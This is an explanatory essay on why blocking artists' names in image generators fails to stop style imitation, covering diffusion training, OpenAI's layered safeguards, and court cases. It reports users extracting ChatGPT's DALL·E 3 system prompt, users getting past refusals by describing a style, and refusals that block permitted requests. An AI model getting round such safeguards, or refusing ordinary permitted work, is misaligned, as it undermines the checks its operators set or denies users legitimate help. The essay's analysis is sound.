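# Why blocking artists' names does not stop AI systems imitating their styles

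## How image generators learn artists' names and where filters act

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or OpenAI's DALL·E 3, is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. People who used the early versions soon noticed that adding "in the style of" and an artist's name to the prompt tends to make the picture look like that artist's work, and the habit spread. Su, Shechtman and colleagues (2025) sampled 10,000 prompts from Midjourney users for *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* and found that 14.7% contained one artist's name and a further 10.8% contained several.

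Many artists object to AI systems imitating their styles, and several image and music generators now refuse requests that name an artist. They still accept requests that describe the artist's traits (thick paint, swirling skies, yellow against deep blue) without giving the name. To understand why a description might have the same effect as the name, we need to know what the name does inside the model and where a company can intervene.

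### How a name comes to stand for a style

A text-to-image model learns from pictures with captions. For the first popular models, the captions came from the web, largely from the "alt text" that people attach to images for search engines and screen readers. The best-known collection is LAION, from a German nonprofit of the same name. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) puts the collection at 5 billion images from 3 billion web pages, including copyrighted art, with little filtering beyond the removal of very short or wrong captions.

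Most of these models use a method called diffusion, and *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* sets out the steps (2026). Take a picture x₀ and its caption. A text encoder, the part of the generator that turns text into numbers, converts the caption into a list of numbers c. Add random noise ε to the picture to get a spoiled version xₜ, where t stands for the amount of noise. A network receives xₜ, t and c and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights so as to shrink the squared error:

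‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t, c)‖²

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time. At every step, it also gives the network the numbers that represent the prompt.

The network can learn to link a painter's name to a style even though the training procedure never mentions style. Suppose a few hundred captions contain the same painter's name, and the pictures they accompany share a palette and a way of handling light. The network then predicts the noise better if it treats the name as evidence for that palette and light. Captions seldom describe brushwork, so the name is often the only word in the caption that carries the information. It comes to stand for a set of traits that would otherwise take a paragraph to describe.

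A further technique strengthens the effect of an artist's name. The training recipe in *MONET* (2026) replaces the caption with an empty one 10% of the time, which is standard practice. The network thus learns to predict both with and without text. When generating an image, the program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, including whatever the artist's name contributes.

The text encoder matters as much as the network that generates the image. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the text encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that also has an image encoder. Training brings the numbers for a picture and the numbers for its description closer together. *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a dog, which should lie closer to "a dog" than to "a cat" after training. CLIP also links artists'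 names to their paintings. *Name Your Style* (2022) reports a test in which researchers fed artists' names into CLIP's text encoder and paintings into its image encoder, then compared every name with every artist's work. Names matched their own artists' paintings markedly better than anyone else's. *Bridging Text and Image for Artist Style Transfer via Contrastive Learning* (2024) reports the same pattern across all of WikiArt, a large online collection of paintings.

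*How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many captioned training pictures four early open models needed to imitate a named artist's style. For 400 classical and 400 modern artists, the researchers counted the training pictures that had the artist's name in the caption and passed a check for the artist's style. Each model then made 1,000 pictures per artist from prompts such as "A painting in the style of X". The researchers scored how close these pictures were in style to the artist's own works, using image embeddings (the numbers an image encoder produces). The score rose sharply once an artist had between 210 and 420 training pictures, depending on the model and the group of artists. Van Gogh had about 213,000, while Robert Goodnough, an American abstract painter, had 57, and putting his name in a prompt did little to reproduce his style.

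These thresholds describe a group of artists and don't show when any particular painter becomes easy to imitate. They seem sound as estimates, because when the researchers trained models on new concepts with varying numbers of pictures, the thresholds were within about 10% of the original ones. But a low count doesn't protect an artist permanently, since anyone with an open model can "fine-tune" it (train it a little further) on one person's work. Shan and colleagues found that 20 pieces could be enough, with under 20 minutes of computing on a cheap graphics card.

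### Greg Rutkowski, 2022

Greg Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy landscapes in a classical style, many of them for games such as Dungeons & Dragons and Magic: The Gathering. Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022. By mid-September, a website that tracked its prompts had counted his name about 93,000 times, according to *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci each had about 2,000 or fewer. Rutkowski's name was also popular on Artbreeder, another image-making site, where *Stylebreeder* (2024) counts 521,464 uses of it in prompts, the third-highest total for any artist.

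Rutkowski is much less famous than Picasso, so fame does not explain it. He had put many high-quality images on ArtStation, a portfolio site that data collectors scraped heavily. He had also written English alt text for people with impaired sight, which gave the training data clean pairs of picture and caption. An earlier generator, Disco Diffusion, had offered his name as an example prompt, and users copied it. Rutkowski first thought the attention might bring a new audience. Then he searched for his name and found pictures labelled with it that he had not made.

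In November 2022, users of Stable Diffusion 2 found that typing "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" produced nothing like his paintings. Stability AI, which made the model, had replaced OpenAI's text encoder, CLIP, with LAION's OpenCLIP, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," wrote Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, and Fortune (2022) reported the same explanation. Mostaque denied that the company had blocked Rutkowski or deleted his pictures, as many users had assumed. The paintings were still in the training data, but the new encoder didn't link them to his name.

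The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* declared every other artist gone as well, which was too strong, at least for version 2.1, released within weeks. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) promised that many old prompts would work again. Verma and colleagues found that version 2.1 did imitate artists by name once the training data held about 290 to 330 of their pictures, compared with about 210 to 300 for version 1.5. So the change of encoder made the names of artists with few captioned works less effective but left the most heavily represented ones usable.

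The episode shows that a model can stop responding to an artist's name but keep what it learned from the pictures, and other words may still produce the style. Su and colleagues found something similar in two newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, where adding an artist's name often changed the image little or not at all, even in a short prompt. They guessed that the developers had filtered the training data, and thought the models might still reproduce a style from a description, though they did not measure this.

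Captions may be another cause. *FineGRAIN* (2025) notes that developers now often train on detailed captions written by other models. The *MONET* recipe, for instance, uses captions from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and InternVL3-8B. Such a model may well caption a painting "misty valley, warm light, loose oil brushwork" without naming the painter. A generator trained on captions like that would respond weakly to the name and strongly to the description. This is conjecture for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, but if it is right, blocking names will matter less with each generation of models.

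### What "style" means here

Here, an artist's style means the traits that recur across the artist's works: palette, line, brushwork, composition, medium and favourite subjects. Subjects are included because generators do not cleanly separate them from the manner of painting, although some critics would call a dragon content and only the way it is painted style. An artist's name can bring in the things the artist usually paints as well as the way the artist paints them, which is why Su and colleagues put many different names into the same prompts when they built their test set.

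Verma and colleagues call the reproduction of a specific training image memorisation. A near-duplicate of Rutkowski's "Castle Defense" would be an example. They use imitation to mean that an artist's style is recognisable in new pictures from varied prompts, even if those pictures don't resemble any single work. This would include a castle that Rutkowski never painted, shown in his light and with his kind of sky. Artist-name filters are mainly meant to prevent imitation.

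Style is also a matter of degree. Su and colleagues made pairs of pictures from the same prompt and random starting point, one with an artist's name and one without, and scored how similar they were. For SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, the average similarity was 0.571 with short prompts and 0.738 with long, detailed ones, so adding the name changed the picture less when the prompt was longer.

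### The path of one request

Suppose someone typed "a castle under siege in the style of Greg Rutkowski" into ChatGPT in October 2023, when OpenAI was adding DALL·E 3 to it. ChatGPT turned users' requests into prompts, and DALL·E 3 made images from them. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) lists five measures around the generator: refusals by ChatGPT, classifiers that check the incoming prompt, blocklists, prompt transformations and classifiers that check the finished image. Developers can also intervene at a sixth point by changing the generator's own weights. OpenAI did not publish the exact order in which the measures run, so they are listed here in a convenient order.

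A blocklist compares the text of a prompt with a stored list of strings. This takes little compute and matches only the exact strings on the list. If "Greg Rutkowski" is listed, the filter blocks any prompt that contains that name.

ChatGPT can also decline to write the prompt. Because a language model makes this decision by following instructions, it can catch a misspelt name that a list of strings would miss. OpenAI used both methods for living artists.

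A prompt classifier is a model that judges what a request means before an image is generated. OpenAI ran classifiers such as its Moderation API over the messages between ChatGPT and the user. These classifiers could miss what OpenAI called visual synonyms, which are harmless words that still produce the unwanted picture. For example, testers who wanted a picture of blood could ask for "red liquid".

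The next step is prompt rewriting, in which a language model replaces the user's text before it reaches the generator. OpenAI used it partly to produce better pictures from vague requests and partly to enforce rules, by removing the names of public figures and making branded objects generic. In one of its examples, "Lebron James as a jockey" became "A professional basketball player as a jockey". Whether replacing a name with a description protects anybody depends on how much the remaining words reveal. OpenAI gave a similar example for artists, pairing a "Picasso-inspired cat with abstract features and bright, bold colors" with the same description without Picasso's name.

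If a request reaches the generator, the model's weights determine what images it can produce. A developer can leave pictures out of the training data, as OpenAI did with the most explicit sexual and violent material, or edit the trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen style, a technique known as concept erasure.

Last, an output classifier checks the finished image before the user sees it. It analyzes only the image, so it works the same way whether or not the user typed an artist's name.

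OpenAI's system card reports how often these controls blocked pictures of public figures. OpenAI ran 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce a recognisable person. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which included the output classifier, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7% still produced a picture of a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one. The card has no such breakdown for artists' styles, and success with faces is weak evidence about styles, because hundreds of artists can share a palette, while a face identifies one person.

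OpenAI's system has changed since 2023. In 2025 OpenAI built image generation into its chat model GPT-4o instead of using a separate DALL·E model (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). ChatGPT Images 2.0 added a thinking mode that can search the web and develop a basic prompt into a researched picture (*ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card*, 2026). The layers of control have carried over from release to release, and according to OpenAI, the safety measures in Images 2.5 rest on the same foundations as those in Images 2.0 (*ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, 2026). The 2023 list still shows where a company can intervene, but it is less useful as a description of OpenAI's current system.

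### Name filters and their two errors

A name filter is a control that refuses or alters a request because it contains a listed name. A blocklist acts when the prompt contains a listed string, while a language model told to refuse named artists acts when it recognises that the prompt names one, however the name is spelled. A control is a name filter if deleting the name, and changing nothing else, gets the request through even when the picture would come out the same. A chat model that refuses a description because it infers which artist the user means is acting as a prompt classifier rather than a name filter.

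A name filter can go wrong in two ways.

A name filter can miss an imitation, most obviously when the user describes the style without naming the artist, but a strict blocklist also fails on aliases. The earlier version of Verma, Rassin and colleagues' threshold study, *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024), examined artists whom a model imitated well despite very few training pictures. Gustav Adolf Mossa had 19 under his full name but 15,850 under "Mossa". A blocklist with only his full name would still allow "Mossa", the more effective of the two.

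A name filter can also block an innocent request. Someone may want a picture of a visitor reading a Rutkowski art book, or may share an artist's surname. In other cases, the name may have no effect on the picture. If the artist has only 57 pictures in the training data, or the model hardly responds to names, a refusal prevents no imitation. The refusal rate, the share of requests for which a system returns no picture on policy grounds, counts all these refusals along with the justified ones and omits imitations that the filter fails to stop. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a filter protects anybody's style.

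A company can catch more aliases if it accepts blocking more prompts by mistake. Adding "Mossa" to the list, for example, blocks prompts that use the alias, but also prompts that name anyone else called Mossa. When a prompt describes the style instead, there is no name to add, so the company would have to list the traits themselves. Many people who have never heard of Greg Rutkowski use "misty", "castle" and "oil painting" in their prompts.

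## What blocking a name is for: four views

Users can get past a name filter by describing the style, and a filter that blocked traits instead of names would also stop people who only want a misty castle. Whether that makes name filters a failure depends on their purpose, which people disagree about. Some want companies to stop accepting artists' names. Others want a model to judge the request or the finished picture, whatever words the user chose. A third group wants developers to remove the style from the generator. A fourth thinks nobody should own a style and companies should not restrict its use.

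Most of the evidence on this dispute comes from company policies and court papers, which show what companies and judges intend but contain almost no measurements of how well a filter protects a style.

### What artists object to

Greg Rutkowski searched for his own name in 2022 and found pictures he hadn't painted. A company can deal with much of this mislabelling by refusing prompts that contain his name. A closely related worry is endorsement, because customers may assume that an artist agreed if a company advertises that its product can work in the artist's style.

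Artists also fear losing work. A games publisher that can get a castle in Rutkowski's style for almost nothing has less reason to hire Rutkowski. Su and colleagues mention the risk that generated pictures become indistinguishable from the artist's own. The picture causes this harm, which is just as great if the user never typed a name.

The largest protests have been about training. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*, reports more than 47,500 signatures on an October 2024 statement against the unlicensed use of artists' work to train AI. In March 2025 more than 400 artists, including Paul McCartney and Cate Blanchett, sent a letter urging action against companies that exploit copyrighted works without permission. Filtering prompts cannot satisfy these protesters, because they object to training, which happened before any user wrote a prompt.

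A name filter therefore helps with mislabelling and false endorsement, but it does not affect whether AI systems are trained on artists' work. Its effect on artists' income depends on how easily users can get the style without the name.

### Block the name

The case for blocking names is mostly practical. A list of names costs little to run, and its makers can check it by typing in the names. Users who get a clear refusal know what to change. Artists can also ask a company to block their names, but they could hardly ask it to block "warm light" or "loose brushwork". According to OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, the company already offers a form to public figures who don't want its models to depict them. A list of artists could work the same way.

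Naming an artist is also the obvious way to ask for a style, and about a quarter of the Midjourney prompts that Su and colleagues sampled named at least one. If most of the people who wrote those prompts would give up or settle for something else after a refusal, a crude filter would prevent a lot of imitation.

That share may be unusually high, because Midjourney encouraged the habit. Its chief executive, David Holz, posted a link to a spreadsheet of 4,700 artists on Discord, the chat platform where Midjourney's generator ran, and called it "our style list". The episode appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's August 2024 ruling in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, a lawsuit by ten artists. Prompts to a service that never advertised artists' names might contain fewer of them.

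A name filter would also leave most of the sample alone, since 74.5% of the prompts named no artist. Some of those may have described an artist's style, but the count doesn't separate them. Deleting one of three artists' names also tends to change the picture less than deleting the only one. With short prompts in SDXL, Su and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.571 between pictures made with no artist's name and with one, 0.711 between one name and two, and 0.782 between two and three.

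In March 2025, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o's pictures could resemble some artists' work when the prompt used their names, and that this had raised concerns in the creative community. It said it had chosen "a conservative approach" while it learned how artists used the tool. It added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist but did not promise that the style itself would be unavailable.

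### Three adjectives, a movement and a medium

In 2023 OpenAI handled names differently. ChatGPT wrote the prompts for DALL·E 3, following a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a company gives a chat model before the user's first message. Users got ChatGPT to print these instructions. Willison (2023) quoted the passage on artists on 7 October, and The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* published the full text.

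The instructions barred ChatGPT from making images in the style of artists whose last work was less than 100 years old. They gave Picasso and Frida Kahlo as examples of barred artists, and Van Gogh and Klimt as examples of artists it could name. When a user named a barred artist, ChatGPT had to replace the name with "three adjectives that capture key aspects of the style", an artistic movement or era, and the artist's main medium.

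So a request for a garden in the style of Frida Kahlo might have reached DALL·E 3 as "a vivid, symbolic, dreamlike garden, Mexican surrealism, oil painting." This wording is invented, but it follows the instructions. If the user asked, ChatGPT had to reply that it couldn't reference this artist, without mentioning the policy.

OpenAI did not officially confirm the text. The Decoder thought it was genuine because ChatGPT gave the same text to different accounts, and a model making it up would probably have varied the wording. The text also fits the DALL·E 3 system card's description of prompt rewriting, although OpenAI publicly referred to living artists and the instructions covered many dead ones.

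The same instructions required ChatGPT to keep an artist's style in the new text but remove a celebrity's identity. For celebrities, it had to use "generic descriptions that don't divulge any information about their identities", apart from gender and physique. It couldn't even write "president", because the title might reveal who the person was.

This fits poorly with the idea that OpenAI was trying to prevent imitation. A model with a good deal of knowledge about art described Kahlo's traits for users who had never thought of doing so themselves. The design makes more sense if OpenAI wanted to avoid using artists' names and didn't mind users getting something close to the style. Three adjectives may well lose most of what makes a painter recognisable, but how close they can get needs to be measured.

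By 2025 ChatGPT was refusing such requests, and users learned to write the description themselves. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a user complained about refusals after asking for a picture in the style of Alex Webb, a living photographer. Another member explained the rule, suggested describing the look instead, and gave a sample prompt asking for layered composition, deep shadows and people interacting at different depths. The first user concluded that imitating a style now meant being more specific. The thread doesn't show whether the new picture looked like Webb's work.

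### Studio Ghibli, March 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator on 25 March 2025. Users could upload a photo and ask for it in another style, and within days social media was full of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio behind *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made one his profile picture.

Some users then began to get refusals that mentioned copyright. Jackson took OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists to mean that the company had halted the trend. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* first reported that ChatGPT appeared to have disabled the style, then added that some requests had failed and others had worked in its own tests. The Decoder suspected that the language model was producing the warnings without being instructed to. OpenAI clarified that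 it still prevented images in the style of "individual living artists" but allowed "broader studio styles", which people had used for "delightful and inspired original fan creations".

The distinction is awkward in Ghibli's case because Hayao Miyazaki co-founded the studio and directed both of those films. Under OpenAI's rule, ChatGPT should refuse to draw a street in Miyazaki's style but agree to draw the same street in Ghibli's, although many users would expect much the same picture from either request. Jackson recalls a 2016 documentary in which Miyazaki called AI-generated work "creepy stuff" and said he would never want to use it in his own work.

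One could defend the distinction by arguing that many people create a studio's style and that it doesn't identify a single person. In its statement, OpenAI instead cited the pleasure people took in the pictures, which would be an equally good reason to allow the styles of individual painters.

OpenAI had also loosened its rule for studios since 2023, when the DALL·E 3 instructions told ChatGPT to replace the name of any "creative professional or studio" with a description. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) saw the new tool as part of a wider shift in OpenAI's attitude to content moderation.

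OpenAI's later documents add nothing about individual artists. Its image policy, updated in July 2025, prohibits users from violating other people's intellectual property but does not mention style. Neither the *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor the card for Images 2.5 mentions artists' styles. The refusal may well still apply, but the cards give no figures for how often it works.

Adobe has a stricter rule for its stock-image marketplace. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, last updated on 11 June 2026, bars artists' names from the titles, keywords and prompts of AI-generated images. It also bars phrases such as "in the style of", "inspired by" and "in the tradition of", and it makes no exception for dead artists. Contributors can still describe thick paint and swirling skies. Su and colleagues point out that it is unclear how a platform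 can detect a violation without seeing the prompt, and they built their collection of 1.95 million generated images to help with that problem.

### Judge the meaning

An artist who loses a commission to an imitation has little reason to care which words produced it. This is the main argument for judging the meaning of a request, or the look of the picture, instead of checking for a name. A prompt classifier could catch "Mossa" without the first name, a misspelling, or a description such as "the Polish painter who does castles for fantasy card games". An output classifier could assess the picture without using the prompt.

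This approach could also be fairer to users. A classifier that correctly interpreted the request would allow a picture of someone reading a Rutkowski art book, which a blocklist filters out.

OpenAI already has much of what it would need to check for imitated styles. For Images 2.5, it runs a language model over each request before generation, then uses a second model, trained to reason about the user's intent and the company's policies, to check what goes into the generator and what comes out. The published tests cover areas such as sexual content, hate, violence, extremism, self-harm and politics, but not artists' styles. OpenAI could presumably add styles as a category, but it would first have to decide what counts as a violation.

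That decision is hard because two people can type the same prompt, "misty castle, warm light, loose oil brushwork", when one is thinking of Rutkowski and the other has never heard of him. A prompt classifier can't distinguish them, and even a perfect output classifier will treat identical pictures alike. People who favour judging the picture can accept this, because they care about the effect on the artist and not about what the user intended. But the system may then refuse to help a painter whose own style happens to be close to Rutkowski's.

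Judgement also leads to mistaken refusals. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o with prompts from outside testers who were trying to get round its safeguards, adding the chat model's refusals to the other checks cut the system's score for letting permitted requests through from 94.1% to 85.6%. Those figures cover all of OpenAI's policies. The boundary of a style is vaguer than most of the boundaries OpenAI enforces, so mistakes would probably be more common for requests about style.

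### Change what the model has learned

A filter on requests leaves the generator able to produce the style. With an open model such as Stable Diffusion, anyone can download the weights and run them without the company's blocklist or classifiers. People who want to change the model conclude that the protection has to be in the weights. A developer can leave an artist's work out of the training data, or apply concept erasure after training. Leaving the work out also addresses the complaint about consent, which checks on prompts or images cannot do.

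The artists in *Andersen* base a legal theory on a version of this view. They argue that Stable Diffusion itself contains their works, so distributing the model amounts to distributing the pictures. The judge let the theory go forward in August 2024. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024), he held that a work might be present as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" and that this did not bar the claim at such an early stage.

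The artists quote a boast by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. He seems to have been exaggerating. Spread over the 5 billion pictures in the LAION collection, two gigabytes is less than half a byte per picture, so the file can't hold copies of most of them. DeviantArt, one of the defendants, cited research in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined 350,000 of the most duplicated training images and found 109 near-copies among the outputs. The file has far more room for patterns that many pictures share, such as a painter's style. The artists are therefore in an odd position, because copyright gives the least protection to style, which the model seems to have kept most reliably.

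Changing the model has practical limits too. Rutkowski shares his treatment of light and skies with other painters, so thoroughly removing it would damage the model's ability to paint in other styles. Anyone with an open model can also restore a style by fine-tuning the model on about 20 pictures. Stable Diffusion 2 showed that a name can stop working while the paintings remain in the training data.

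### Leave style free

One view is that an AI system that imitates a style is doing nothing new, because artists have always borrowed from each other. Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI* (2023) uses the example of Jack Kirby, one of the most influential comic-book artists. Many later artists have made work that evokes Kirby's. Few people would call them all copyists, and it would be difficult to decide where Kirby's style ended and the particular expression in his drawings began.

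A right over style would also restrict human artists. Rutkowski paints fantasy landscapes in a classical style that he did not invent. If earlier painters or their heirs could own that style, he might have needed their permission. Large companies would be best placed to collect and enforce such rights, and an unknown illustrator would struggle to fight them.

The usual reply is that AI imitation is different because of its scale. A human imitator needs years of practice and then produces one painting at a time. Stable Diffusion's users had typed Rutkowski's name about 93,000 times within weeks of its release. People may have tolerated imitation in the past because it was slow, in which case that history doesn't settle whether they should tolerate it from AI. Defenders of the freedom to imitate styles can answer that photography and printing also made pictures cheap, and that society protected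 particular pictures without giving anyone exclusive rights to a style.

Someone who holds this view can still want companies to block names. They might think that anyone may paint misty castles but that no company should use Rutkowski's name to sell them. OpenAI's three-adjective rule fits both beliefs quite well, because it gives the user a description of the style and keeps the artist's name out of the prompt.

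### The law on style

Copyright in the United States covers particular works. Artists can sue over a copy of a painting, or over a new picture that takes too much of its detail, but they have no general claim to a palette or a way of handling light. However, Creative Commons notes that some case law gives style a degree of protection. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987), for example, a federal court in New York treated similarity of style as significant when it found that a film poster had infringed a *New Yorker* cover, though the poster had also copied many details of the drawing.

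In July 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses, but advised against extending it to artistic style for the time being. Its May 2025 pre-publication report on AI training discussed guardrails, which are controls that stop a model from producing infringing material. The Office thought effective guardrails would help a developer defend its training as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. It also thought output in a similar style could harm the market for the original works, which would weaken that defence.

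Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to take proportionate technical measures against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. OpenAI and Google have signed it. The code is voluntary and concerns infringing copies, so it does not require companies to block a style, whether the user names the artist or describes the work.

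*Andersen* is the case most directly about artists' names. Three artists began it in January 2023, and Rutkowski and six others joined later. The defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the original claims. One of them, as Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* explains, was that the companies had misused the artists' names to promote products that made images "in the style of" their work.

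Five of the artists, including Rutkowski, then made claims under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false endorsement. They argued that Midjourney's list of 4,700 names and a public showcase of users' pictures made it look as if they endorsed the product. The companies replied that merely mentioning names as prompts implied no endorsement, according to The Fashion Law's *Artists v. AI*. The artists also claimed that Midjourney let users copy their trade dress, the distinctive look by which buyers recognise a product's source.

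Orrick allowed both claims to proceed in August 2024. A judge has to assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is little indication of who will win. He wrote that the artists had no protection over "gritty fantasy paintings" as such, and he acknowledged a leading treatise's statement that courts "have almost uniformly said no" on whether trademark law protects an artist's style. He thought this case might be different because of the allegation that CLIP acted as a database of artists' looks and because Midjourney had used the artists' names.

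Companies thus have a reason to block names that is unrelated to how the pictures look. Without the list and the showcase, the endorsement claim would have had little support. The artists also supported their copyright claims with pictures that Midjourney had made from prompts containing their names. A name filter would lower the risk of both kinds of claim even if users could always get an artist's style by describing it, though the claims about training would remain. This may partly explain why companies find name filters attractive, whether or not the filters help artists.

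The case has no trial date, and its next major hearing is on 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). AI companies are also using the argument that style is free to copy in another case. In October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a suit over about 104,000 car photographs, arguing among other things that the outputs copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

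The film studios' suits against Midjourney are larger but less relevant to style, because the studios own characters, which copyright can protect. Disney and NBCUniversal sued in June 2025, and the court later added Warner Bros.' claims to the same case. *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) reported that Midjourney demanded to know how the studios used AI themselves. According to Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*, the court allowed only limited questions, including some on technological safeguards.

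In the summer of 2026, Midjourney was still trying to narrow the case after a Supreme Court ruling in March that limited internet providers' liability for their users' infringement. The studios answered that a company could still be liable for intentionally promoting infringement, Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a procedure under which Midjourney must hand over the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its models, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). A ruling on what Midjourney should have blocked would apply to painters' styles only by analogy.

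### When has a filter failed?

The views differ on two cases. In the first, a user describes an artist's style without naming the artist and gets a picture recognisably in that style. In the second, the system blocks the name of an artist whose style the model couldn't have imitated anyway.

| View | A description produces the style | The system refuses a harmless name |
|---|---|---|
| Block the name | No failure, if the aim was to keep the name out | A tolerable cost of a simple rule |
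| Judge the meaning | Failure | Failure |
| Change the model | Failure, because the model can still produce the style | An unnecessary refusal, but a side issue |
| Leave style free | The right result | Failure, unless using the name would mislead people |

A filter meant only to block names has not failed when a description of an artist's style gets through. Critics who call name filters useless often assume they were meant to prevent imitation. Companies encourage this confusion when they present a rule about names as an answer to artists' concerns about style.

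Some supporters of name filters want to reduce imitation by making it more trouble. They judge a filter by how many users get through, so for them a few successful descriptions don't prove that it fails. Suppose every request that names an artist would have produced the style without the filter. Let *r* be the share of refused users who try again with a description, and *s* the share of those attempts that produce the style. The filter then prevents 1 − *r* × *s* of the imitations. If half of the users try again and 60% of them succeed, it prevents 70%. These numbers are made up, and the Midjourney sample can't supply real ones because it doesn't show what people do after a refusal.

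The three-adjective rule looks worse on this calculation. A plain refusal leaves users to write their own description, but under this rule ChatGPT wrote one for everyone, which makes *r* equal to 1. With the same success rate, the share of imitations prevented falls from 70% to 40%.

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether an artist should have any say over a manner of painting, and no experiment will resolve it. But the views also depend on three questions of fact. The first is how much of a style a description recovers. If it recovers little, a name filter protects artists better than its critics think, and OpenAI's adjectives were fairly harmless. The second is whether a classifier can recognise a style that nobody has named without also refusing pictures that merely share a palette or a subject. If it can't, judging the meaning will work for little beyond aliases and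 thinly disguised names. The third is whether changing a model removes the style or only breaks its link to the name. If it only breaks the link, the developer has built another name filter into the weights, at greater expense.

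## What earlier word filters showed

Companies had been filtering words for more than twenty years before OpenAI told ChatGPT not to name living painters. They had blocked song titles, political news and hashtags about eating disorders, and people kept finding ways round the lists. This history helps to settle whether the problem with name filters is peculiar to art or affects any filter that matches words, though it doesn't measure how much of a painter's style a description recovers.

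To get around word filters, people have mostly misspelled the blocked word, agreed on a code word for it, or described what they meant in ordinary language. Once a company learns of a misspelling or code word, it can add it to its list. Descriptions are harder to block because people also use the same words for innocent purposes.

### Misspelt songs on Napster

Napster let people copy music files from each other's computers and kept a central index of the files, under whatever names users had given them. In March 2001 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal court in San Francisco, ordered Napster to remove the record companies' songs from the index. For each song, the companies had to supply the artist's name, the title, a statement that they owned it and the name of at least one offending file. Napster then had three business days to block it.

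Napster (2001) described the filter in its first compliance report to the court. When a user logged in, the filter compared the names of the user's files with a list of artists and titles, and then with a list of known file names. If a file name contained both "Metallica" and "Enter Sandman", the filter kept the file out of the index. Because the filter didn't analyse the music, it could match only what people had typed, which is also the weakness of a blocklist of painters' names.

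Users soon changed how they spelled file names. In its third report, dated 3 April, Napster (2001) listed files labelled "John Llennon" and "Penny Llane", which the record companies had found on the service. Pew Research Center's *The Music Downloading Deluge* (2001) mentioned a Bruce Springsteen track labelled "Bawn in the USA". Another company, Aimster, offered a program that turned file names into Pig Latin, until Napster got Aimster to withdraw it.

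Keeping up with the misspellings took a lot of work. Napster hired 15 people to look for them and put about 30% of its workforce on the task. It also paid $750,000 for six months' access to a database of variants from the company Gracenote, which had 50 for the band 'N Sync alone. By April, Napster was blocking about 311,500 artist-title pairs, up from 26,000 three weeks earlier, and had added 142,000 variant names and titles to its list.

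This effort seems to have stopped the simplest searches. The record companies said they had found more than 70% of their songs by searching for the correct artist and title. Napster replied in a report that its improvements had since cut that share to zero, and that most of what remained was under unusual spellings. Napster's lawyers wrote the report to persuade a judge, but it is plausible that searches for exact names had stopped working while unusual spellings still got through.

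Napster could have caught more variants by matching titles without artists, but that would have blocked many innocent files. One music publisher owned an arrangement of "Ave Maria", and blocking the title would have removed more than 200 others. Even matching both artist and title blocked Pat Boone's cover of "Enter Sandman", as well as live recordings that Metallica hadn't asked Napster to block. The record companies' automated searches also produced errors, such as reporting a file of "Sex on the Beach" by the Vengaboys as the Beach Boys' "Fun, Fun, Fun", apparently because its owner kept it in a folder called "fun stuff".

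After three months, Patel decided that Napster still wasn't complying well enough. By then Napster had installed a new filter that used audio fingerprinting to identify recordings from their sound. The appeal court agreed in March 2002 that the old filter had been vulnerable to "user-defined variations in file names", according to FindLaw's *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc*. The new filter didn't depend on file names, but some songs still got through, and the court upheld Patel's order to keep file transfers switched off until the new filter worked better.

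Companies that filter artists' names can't use this solution directly. Audio fingerprinting works by matching a shared file to the recording it was copied from, but a new picture in Rutkowski's style isn't a copy of any painting.

### Code words and their readers

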